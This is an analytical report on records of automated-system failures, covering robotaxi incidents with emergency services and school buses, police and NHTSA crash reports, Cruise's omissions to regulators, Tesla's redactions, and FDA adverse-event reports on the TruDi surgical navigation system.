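Other entries in these logs have little to do with how the car drives. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that Austin's emergency services recorded 99 "sleepers" in Waymo's first nine months of service there, meaning passengers who nod off and don't answer when a remote worker speaks to them through the car's speakers. Waymo's protocols often require the worker to call 911, and if the worker can't tell what is wrong with the passenger, dispatchers may treat the call as a possible heart attack.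 Having no driver in the car places a real burden on public emergency services in these cases, but someone counting driving errors should leave the calls out.

### A blocked ambulance and ignored hand signals

On March 1, 2026, a Waymo picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. A bystander filmed it, and Waymo and emergency medical officials confirmed what the video showed, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). A police officer drove the car out of the way. The episode lasted under three minutes, and police said it had no serious consequences, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

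The city council hearing that followed produced more evidence than the video that made the case famous. Officials told the council that they expect robotaxi companies to draw a virtual boundary of roughly 1,000 feet around a major emergency and keep their cars outside it. On March 1 the companies did not do this quickly enough or over a large enough area. Police lieutenant William White said officers had noticed since July 2023 that the cars struggled when a person was directing traffic, and that the cars complied more with traffic signals than with officers, according to The Austin Chronicle. Police in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco had told the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) much the same.

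These accounts seem to conflict with a test from December 2024. *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* (Hawkins, 2024) reports that an independent evaluation by the testing company TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's cars can detect emergency vehicles and respond to hand signals from traffic police. Both could be right, because the evaluation tested whether the cars have the ability, while the officers were describing streets full of flashing lights, closed lanes and people on foot. Officers also have no reason to record the times a robotaxi obeys them. Their evidence still shows that the problem is real and has lasted for years, but neither it nor the test gives the share of hand signals that the cars get wrong.

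### CNN's 1,200 incidents and Waymo's reply

CNN (2026), an investigation broadcast in June, is the largest collection of local records so far. Its reporters examined data on about 1,200 incidents from calls for service, police reports and city council meetings. They found hundreds of cases in which Waymos had put people in potentially dangerous situations. One drove onto light rail tracks in Phoenix with a passenger inside, and another appeared to cross a double yellow line in Austin and drive on the wrong side of the road. Others failed to stop for emergency vehicles or blocked their route. Carroll told CNN that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars.

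Waymo answered that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, according to SFist's *As Waymo works to solve problems, it creates new ones* (2026). The arithmetic supports that narrow claim. Waymo says it completes more than half a million rides a week. At that pace it would complete about 26 million a year, and 1,200 incidents would be roughly one for every 22,000 of those rides.

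But that figure could be far too low, because nobody has to keep the records it relies on. CNN called the incidents a snapshot and said federal and state rules don't require Waymo to fully track near misses. If one incident in 20 left a record that reporters could find, the rate would be about one in 1,100 rides. The figure could also be too high as a measure of driving errors, because some of the police reports CNN reviewed were about suspects who had used Waymos as getaway cars.

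Rides are also a poor measure of exposure for this kind of failure. The car in Dallas was empty, so it wasn't on a ride. For someone waiting for an ambulance, the relevant rate is how often a robotaxi that comes near an emergency gets in the way. Calculating it requires a count of all the times a robotaxi came near an emergency, which Waymo could probably estimate from its logs but a city can't.

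Waymo also told CNN that its cars have 13 times fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside research group, supports the general point, using the companies' crash reports with duplicates and irrelevant cases removed. This is a serious point in Waymo's favour, but a fleet with very few crashes can still hold up fire engines, which is a separate criticism.

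The fleet's growth also makes trends hard to interpret. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 170 million at the end of 2025, so more than a third of its driverless miles came in those six months. Cities would have logged many more incidents in 2026 than before even if the cars had not got any worse.

Lawmakers have so far done more about emergency response than about record keeping. Texas is introducing rules that require robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). SFist noted that a bill to make companies report near misses to regulators failed in Arizona.

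### School buses in Austin

Austin's school district unintentionally built a better record of one failure, illegally passing school buses, than any of these city lists. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In 2024 the district put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who don't, according to School Transportation News, a trade magazine. The registered owner gets the ticket by post, so tickets for Waymo's cars went to Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

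Nobody at the district seems to have noticed a pattern until a case arose in another state. In September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October in response to a media report about the case, according to Michigan Public (2025). According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said the bus had been blocking a driveway its car was leaving and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible.

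The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to review its own footage, and it found 19 violations by Waymos between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said bus drivers had reported none of them, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. If the tickets went out promptly, Waymo could have seen the pattern before the district did.

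On November 5, Waymo wrote to the district's lawyers that it had updated its software to improve how its cars behave around school buses. Five of the 19 violations came after that, according to the district's letter, which School Bus Fleet quoted. Waymo updated the software again on November 17. Three days later, the district asked the company to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, saying its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

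Waymo announced a recall on December 5. A robotaxi recall can consist of only a software update, and the cars stayed in service. Austin ISD's count of illegal school bus passes by Waymo cars reached 20 that month, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The count was 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

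The violations continued after the update, which may have made them rarer, but there were too few to tell. The cameras had caught about 1.5 a week up to November 14, then caught five in the next nine weeks, about three of which were school holidays. At the old rate, six weeks of school would have produced about nine violations on average, but five or fewer would still occur by chance about 12% of the time.

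The footage also cannot show whether Waymos do better than human drivers. The cameras record vehicles that fail to stop, so the district has no count of the times a Waymo stopped and waited as it should.

A second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and makes safety recommendations but can't enforce them. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), examines one of the January cases in detail, a violation on East Oltorf Street on January 12. An empty Waymo coming towards the bus was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent a remote worker in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop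 arms, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The district's video shows a robotaxi stopping and then breaking the law. The NTSB's account adds that the software had been uncertain and that a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. Whether this counts as an AI failure depends on whether the system includes that worker. I would include the worker, since Waymo designed its service to depend on such people, but an engineer would need to fix something different from what the video suggests. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so a list that contains only Waymos leaves out most of them.

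The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March 2026. The agency also reported that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles and that NHTSA had opened its own investigation, a preliminary evaluation, on October 17.

Few other places have a comparable record. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented traffic violations around its buses, and other districts did not respond. Austin's bus drivers hadn't reported anything either, so a district without cameras could easily have the same problem without any record of it.

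### Police reports on crashes

Courts and insurers give police reports a lot of weight because an officer is usually the first outsider on the scene. But the paperwork may not fit a car without a driver. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but didn't ticket it because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", according to AP's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*. The stop became public only because the department posted about it on social media. California has since adopted rules that let police cite the company.

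The best evidence of a robotaxi crash is often the car's own video, and police may not get it. The Phoenix Focal's *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) analysed four years of police records and found that the other driver had fled in 43 of 88 crashes. Experts said confused drivers and sudden braking by the Waymos were possible reasons, while Waymo disputed that its cars are more prone to such crashes. In most of these cases, police never found the driver. Officers repeatedly asked Waymo for footage that never arrived, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026). The company says that, for privacy reasons, it generally requires a warrant or court order. This policy is defensible, but it leaves many of these police reports without the recording that could show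 who caused the crash.

When a crash may involve driver assistance, police usually depend on what the driver tells them. After a crash in Katy, Texas, in 2026, the driver told police that the car was on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. Federal investigators later found that the accelerator was fully pressed.

A driver can override Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator, so the system could have been on, as the driver said, while the driver's foot set the speed. The driver may also have been sincere, because people sometimes press the accelerator thinking it is the brake and then report that the car sped up by itself. But the pedal data make it much less likely that the software caused the speed, so counting the police report as an Autopilot failure would probably have been a mistake.

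Drivers have a reason to blame the software, because any ticket, criminal charge or claim for damages they may face looks less serious if the software was in control. Some have a reason not to mention it, since saying the system was on raises the question of whether they were watching the road. Often the subject never comes up. If the officer doesn't ask, or the form has no place for the answer, the report looks the same as one for an ordinary crash.

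These errors push the count in opposite directions, so a total can look reasonable even when many individual cases are wrong. Suppose 1,000 cars with driver assistance crash, 100 of them with the system on. If police record it in 40 of those 100, and 4% of the other 900 drivers (36 people) wrongly claim it was on, police will have 76 crashes on file as involving driver assistance. That total isn't very far from the true 100, but almost half of the 76 are false.

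A police report is therefore a reason to check the car's event data recorder and the manufacturer's logs, and should seldom be treated as conclusive.

### Reports that officers write with AI

A police report also loses much of its value if the officer didn't really write it. In a Chicago lawsuit over immigration agents' use of force, body camera footage contradicted a report narrative that an agent had drafted with ChatGPT. The agent had given ChatGPT only a short description of an encounter and several images. Judge Sara Ellis wrote in a November 2025 opinion that this use of ChatGPT undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports were inaccurate.

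A chatbot given one sentence and some pictures has to fill in the rest of a police report, and what it adds will tend to sound like other police reports, so the reader can't tell which details the officer saw. After a crash, software that drafts a report from the roadside conversation could easily turn a driver's remark into a fact, changing "he said it was on Autopilot" to "the vehicle was on Autopilot", and a tired officer might sign it.

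The Chicago narrative could be checked because there was camera footage. Without footage, earlier drafts of a report may be the only way to find out what the software added. A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to disclose that they used AI to write a report and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. A lawyer who obtains both versions can see what the officer corrected and question the officer about the rest.

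## Crash reports and investigation files at transport regulators

Companies write the federal crash reports on automated driving, and unlike most police officers who write up a crash, they have a stake in it. NHTSA posts these reports on its website under the Standing General Order, so readers can easily mistake them for the agency's findings. But according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page that carries the data, the agency adds some reference numbers and a submission date to each entry, removes personal details and claimed business secrets, and reproduces the rest as the company submitted it.

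Lawyers typically help prepare the reports. NHTSA estimated in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that each one takes two hours of staff time, made up of an hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a computer manager and a lawyer.

### How the Standing General Order works

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia. Drivers, independent dealers and government bodies do not have to report under it.

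A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it, even if it hasn't checked the claim or doesn't believe it. Notice can come from the car's own data, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit. A robotaxi counts as involved in a crash even if it touches nothing, provided someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to another vehicle's collision.

A crash qualifies for the federal data only if the automated system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. An attempt to switch the system on counts even if the car rejected it. NHTSA's reason for the long window is that handing control from car to driver takes time, and drivers can be confused about who is in control. Tesla's public safety statistics on Full Self-Driving use a five-second window, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). If a driver switches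 the system off ten seconds before hitting something and the air bags deploy, the crash belongs in the federal data but not in Tesla's figures. Because the federal window is so wide, an entry shows only that the system was in use shortly before the crash, and a person may have been driving at the moment of impact.

The deadline depends on the type of system and the harm.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
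|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| An air bag deploys | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
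| Lighter damage, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lighter damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

After filing a five-day report, the company must pass on any important new information it receives, but it doesn't have to look for any. NHTSA expects updates on 9% of driver assistance crashes and 4% of the automated driving crashes that companies report within five days, so the first report is usually the only one. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

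NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets each month. They include the make and model, the road conditions, what the car hit, and the narrative of the crash unless the company has claimed that it is confidential. NHTSA gives the month of the crash but not the day, and it withholds the last six characters of the vehicle identification number (VIN).

Some companies know much more about their crashes than others. If a car sends data to its maker, the maker may learn of an air bag deployment almost at once. The maker of a car without that link may hear of the crash only if the owner calls, and may never learn that driver assistance was on. The better-informed company will report more crashes even if its cars are no worse. But a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, which Senator Markey's office wrote had reportedly happened in multiple fatal Tesla crashes. The order also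 doesn't collect mileage, so the reports alone can't give crash rates.

In early 2025 people speculated publicly that the new administration would repeal the order, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA kept the order but loosened several reporting requirements. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and robotaxi operators no longer have to report light damage when another vehicle hits their car. Consumer Reports (2025), a nonprofit that tests products, objected that the new version exempted some crashes and did little about underreporting.

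The Federal Register notice of May 2026 left the order unchanged. Federal agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect information like this, and the last approval ran for three years from March 2023. NHTSA asked for three more years and said it was planning a rule to write the order into its regulations. The order itself runs until April 2028.

NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal, and some asked for independent checks on what companies report. It declined, saying that verification would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. It also said it already looks at police reports, news stories and complaints, and investigates further where appropriate. Speed is a good reason not to verify a crash before the first report, but it doesn't rule out checking some reports afterwards. In the Cruise case, two filings contained the same serious omission.

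### What Cruise told its regulators

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan hit a woman crossing Market Street in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop.

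According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the contractors who gave the car remote assistance seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. More than 100 employees knew by the time the company briefed officials that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let the "video speak for itself". Its staff didn't mention the dragging aloud, and in three meetings a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly.

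Cruise answered to three main regulators. NHTSA oversees vehicle defects, California's DMV issues permits for driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger services.

| Regulator | What Cruise told or showed it on October 3 | How it learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary without the dragging, a video that failed to play the relevant part, then a written report without the dragging and a copy of the full video | Its staff watched video they had requested |
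| California DMV | A briefing that did not mention the dragging; Cruise's investigators concluded that staff had played or tried to play the full video | From NHTSA's investigators |
| CPUC | A phone call saying that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance; no video | From the full video, which Cruise sent on October 19 |

The written report to NHTSA led to a criminal charge. The form specifically required a description of events after the crash, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Cruise left out the dragging. It sent NHTSA the full video the same day, so the agency had evidence that exposed the omission. An outsider who had only the narrative could not have spotted it. A second report, ten days after the crash, also omitted the dragging. Cruise described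 it in an update the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

The CPUC waited longest for the video. Ashlyn Kong, the analyst who took Cruise's call, already knew of the crash from the news. She stated under penalty of perjury that Cruise's representative did not disclose the dragging on the phone or at a meeting on October 18 (*Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, 2023). A colleague had requested video on October 5, according to the *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa*. On October 11, DMV staff told the CPUC that they were seeking a longer video than the one Cruise had shared with them. The DMV had found out about the dragging by talking to NHTSA, according to the law firm JNY Law. Regulators therefore learned from each other some of what Cruise should have told them.

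Journalists also got an incomplete video. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to the investigation Cruise commissioned, the company was fixated on shifting blame to the Nissan's driver. That driver caused the first impact, so Cruise was correcting an error in early news coverage, but it didn't update its public account after learning about the dragging.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In a blog post that day, Cruise acknowledged the dragging and said it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, "including the full video". Kong called that inaccurate because the CPUC had received the video only after demanding it.

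The CPUC later fined Cruise $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the CPUC had asked it to justify the lower figure. Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and in November 2024 it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the criminal case for three years on condition that Cruise kept to the agreement. The three payments total about $2.1 million, and all were penalties for what Cruise reported rather than for its car's driving.

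The NHTSA settlement also suggests that the omission was not entirely isolated, since Cruise amended four other crash reports to add detail. Cruise also had to start giving NHTSA its mileage, the number of cars in operation and the traffic violations it observed, none of which the Standing General Order requires.

It is less clear whether Cruise meant to deceive its regulators. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But in the criminal case Cruise accepted responsibility for submitting a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Quinn Emanuel gave weight to the attempts to play the full video at briefings, where a bad connection can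 explain why officials missed part of it. The criminal charge concerned the written report, and a bad connection can't explain what was missing from that. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) points out that a company can break the commission's rule against misleading it by leaving out essential facts, whatever it intended, so the CPUC didn't need to settle the question of intent.

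### Tesla's redactions and Waymo's lawsuit

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. The company ticks a box beside each one, brackets the words it wants to withhold from the narrative, and sends NHTSA's lawyers a letter justifying the request. NHTSA tells companies it gives no assurance of privacy for anything else on the form, citing the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* decision.

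For most of a year, Tesla withheld the whole narrative of every robotaxi crash it reported, and it was the only operator to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. In May 2026, Tesla refiled its reports without the confidentiality claims, which made 17 narratives public. They cover crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car.

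Many of the narratives make Tesla look better than the entries did without them. In eight crashes, another road user hit the Tesla, which was stationary in six of them. In five, the car hit a stationary object while the software was driving: a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. Another crash involved a dog that ran into the road, and one began with a punctured tyre.

In the remaining two crashes, remote operators were driving the cars. In July 2025 a robotaxi stopped and would not continue, so the safety monitor asked for help. An operator took over, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026, after another request for help, an operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. At other companies, remote workers typically advise the software and don't drive the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights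 the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

While Tesla withheld the narratives, an outsider could easily have mistaken these two crashes for steering errors by the software. Tesla's reports list the automated system as engaged in all 17 cases, including these two, presumably because it had been on within the 30 seconds before each crash. The software did fail in July by getting stuck, but an engineer trying to prevent a similar crash would also have to look at how Tesla's remote operators drive.

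Tesla had argued that publication would harm it financially because competitors could use the information to assess its progress. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 employees of autonomous vehicle companies, who also saw safety knowledge as private and a source of competitive advantage. The paper found that a company's crash datasets contain knowledge about the models and infrastructure it uses to make its cars safer.

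Those are good reasons to protect sensor recordings and labelled data, but not to withhold a short description of a car backing into a pole. Waymo, Zoox and other operators had published detailed narratives all along, and Tesla's rivals could already count its crashes from the public fields of the crash reports. Electrek argued that secrecy had also hurt Tesla, since readers couldn't tell how many of the crashes were other people's fault.

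Tesla still redacts its reports of crashes involving driver assistance. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA that Tesla was the only company that regularly withheld details of such crashes, and asked why the agency allowed it. NHTSA can partly answer by citing the ruling in the Washington Post's case, in which the judge accepted that releasing crash narratives would cause competitive harm. Tesla may find that harm harder to demonstrate now that it has voluntarily released 17 narratives. Consumer Reports (2026) and other groups commented on public access when NHTSA sought to renew the order. The agency replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential material, but that it would keep reviewing companies' confidentiality claims to see whether it could publish more.

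Waymo had a stronger case for secrecy when it sued the California DMV in January 2022 over its permit application. Hawkins reports in *Waymo sues California DMV to keep driverless crash data under wraps* that Waymo wanted to withhold how its cars handle certain emergencies, steep hills and tight curves, and what the company does when a car tries to go somewhere it shouldn't. It also wanted to protect its process for analysing collisions, which it said could give competitors "strategic insight". It added that disclosure would discourage other companies from developing the technology in California.

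A rival could learn more from that application than from a crash narrative, but so could a San Francisco resident who wanted to know how Waymo had persuaded the state that its cars were ready. The DMV had let Waymo redact the document, and the case began only because the requester challenged those redactions. Nobody opposed the injunction that Waymo won, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would weigh trade secrecy against public access in a contested hearing.

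### Matching redacted entries to police reports

A police report may describe a crash whose details a company has redacted from the federal data. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal got around Tesla's redactions by matching entries in the federal data to police reports from the states.

The public fields in a federal crash entry make it possible to match the entry to a police report. They give the month, the make and model, the type of road, what the car hit and the first 11 of the VIN's 17 characters. Those characters narrow the search to cars of the same type and model year, but many cars share them. A police report normally has the full VIN, the date, the street and the officer's description. If the partial VIN, the month and the circumstances all agree, the two records probably describe the same crash.

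The chance of matching a federal crash entry to the wrong police report depends on how many similar crashes there were. Suppose police in one state recorded 200 crashes of a particular Tesla model in a month, and the federal entry describes a collision with a parked vehicle on a highway. If one crash in 20 fits that description, about ten will match, and the description alone can't identify the right one. If the entry also records a death, and one in 100 such collisions is fatal, the expected number of coincidental matches falls to 0.1. Fatal crashes are therefore the easiest to match, and local news coverage often helps.

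In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that an ongoing investigation had identified three more deadly US crashes despite the redacted federal records. Under the 30-second rule, "engaged" does not necessarily mean that the software was driving at the moment of impact or that it caused the crash. Members of the public also collect such cases, and Sandhaus and colleagues mention a website that compiles deaths involving Autopilot.

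The matched records can make up for each other's weaknesses. The manufacturer may have data on whether driver assistance was on, and the officer's report describes what the manufacturer withheld. Together they can support the claims that a crash occurred and that driver assistance was involved, but seldom the claim that it caused the crash.

Matching works only where outsiders can get police reports. California keeps them from the general public, so matching there depends on news stories, lawsuits and people who were involved. The crashes that reporters match will tend to be severe and from states with open records. They can reveal kinds of failure that the redactions concealed, but they aren't a fair sample of the crashes in the federal file.

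### What NHTSA asks in an investigation

In an investigation, NHTSA writes questions about a particular problem and can demand documents. It can start without a crash report, as the school bus case showed. In preliminary evaluation PE26001, it asked about Waymo's behaviour in school zones. The public copy of Waymo's response includes most of the agency's questions, which cover far more than the crash form does.

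NHTSA asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone and how many times it had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. Investigators could use these figures to calculate how often something goes wrong per school zone crossed. A company's total mileage would be a less suitable measure of exposure because it would include long stretches nowhere near a school.

NHTSA also asked about incidents that never reach the crash data. Waymo had to count complaints from customers and bystanders, legal claims, and citations or letters from school districts and police, going back three years. NHTSA also requested video of relevant incidents, even those Waymo considered not reportable under the Standing General Order. The company had to explain the software's decisions in any potential traffic violation, whether or not the car hit anything.

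For each incident, the agency asked when the car had requested remote assistance, where that help came from and how much delay there was. The answers could reveal mistakes like the one the remote worker made in Austin.

NHTSA also asked Waymo about causes. It requested video synchronised with a rendering of the car's planned path and its predictions of what other road users would do. An investigator could use that to tell whether the software failed to detect a child, detected the child but predicted the wrong movement, or predicted correctly but planned a bad path. The agency also asked for every related test and simulation, including drafts, for software changes made in the previous three years or planned for the next 120 days, and for Waymo's assessment of what had failed.

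Waymo still writes the answers, so unlike a police officer's video, they are not independent evidence. But the company has less room to leave things out, because investigators can compare its summary of an incident with the video, the complaint and the internal analysis. In the Cruise case, the standard report left out the dragging, and NHTSA found the omission by watching video it had requested.

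The public gets much less from this process. The text of the public copy includes the questions but not Waymo's answers. NHTSA publishes most of what companies choose to write on its crash form, but their answers to its more probing questions can remain unpublished.

The questions are still useful because they point to records Waymo may have. NHTSA evidently thinks the company can count how often each car has crossed a school zone. A lawyer suing over a crash outside a school could ask for the same count in discovery.

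## Adverse event reports on medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes far more reports than NHTSA's crash order produces. It receives over two million a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, and most come from manufacturers. These reports matter more for medical AI because few AI devices have been in a trial that measured patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three of the AI devices authorised by December 2025 had published evidence on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

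### What a device report contains

The FDA keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE. Who has to report depends on the harm, according to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*.

| Who learns of the problem | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Must tell the FDA | Must tell the FDA | Must tell the FDA if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
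| Importer | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the manufacturer, on the same condition |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty |
| Doctor, patient or consumer | May report | May report | May report |

Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or five working days for certain high-risk events, and they submit more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, according to Regulatory Focus, a trade publication. Hospitals have no duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so the FDA may never hear of one unless somebody tells the manufacturer.

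Each report contains the device's name, the type of event (death, injury or malfunction), codes for the device and patient problems, and a written description. The manufacturer can add its own assessment. The FDA removes trade secrets and the names of the reporter and the hospital, which makes it hard to match a report to a lawsuit or a hospital's files in the way that journalists matched Tesla's redacted entries to police reports. One event can also produce up to four records, because each source's report is recorded separately.

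The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that a report does not necessarily mean the device caused or contributed to the harm. It also warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow changes over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and the database has no information on how often people use each device.

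In March 2026 the FDA said a new system, AEMS, would replace MAUDE in May. It promised faster publication and easier searching, but no new information in the reports. *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) drew on MAUDE, so the older system was still in use that summer.

### TruDi before and after AI

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, compared the FDA's adverse event reports from before and after the change.

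Before AI was added to the TruDi surgical navigation system, the FDA had received eight reports about the device, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved TruDi giving surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

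Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had her operation in June 2022, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon. Donna Fernihough, who had hers in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. She also alleges that her surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and both suits were still open when it published its report.

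The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases show little about how TruDi works when other surgeons use it. He was also a consultant to Acclarent. A federal database of payments to doctors shows that the company paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury.

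### Why the rise doesn't show what the AI did

TruDi's reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. That increase is too large to be chance, but it could reflect more use, as with Waymo's growing fleet. A new device usually starts in a few hospitals and spreads, and Reuters does not say how many operations used the device.

Reporting also grew across the whole database, from an average of about 1.5 million device records a year for 2018 to 2021 to 2.7 million for 2022 to 2025, according to the FDA's download files. This 80% increase is too small to explain the ninefold increase, but reporting on a single product can change much more than the average. Lawsuits make people more likely to report, a new owner may apply a different standard, and several reports may describe the same operation.

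The injuries are even harder to interpret because only one occurred in the earlier period. If the risk per operation stayed the same and surgeons used TruDi twice as often each year after the change, at least 10 of the 11 injuries would fall in the later period about 15% of the time by chance.

Even if the risk per operation did rise, the AI may not be the cause. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the reported injuries involved the location of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. The new software or some other change to the product may have disrupted the tracking.

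To find out, an investigator would need to compare operations with the AI features on and off, and check the positions TruDi displayed against scans or other evidence of where the instruments were. The lawsuits may already contain some useful evidence. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", but a protective order kept Reuters from seeing them.

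The reports can't be used to rule out the AI as a cause either. They have no field for whether an AI feature was involved, so they would contain little evidence of a connection even if there was one.

Reuters found the same difficulty with other products. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed, but declined to explain each one fully, so outsiders can't check its conclusion. A report on Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, was unusually direct in saying that the algorithm "wrongly labels fetal structures", though it mentioned no harm to a patient. The owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate any safety issue.

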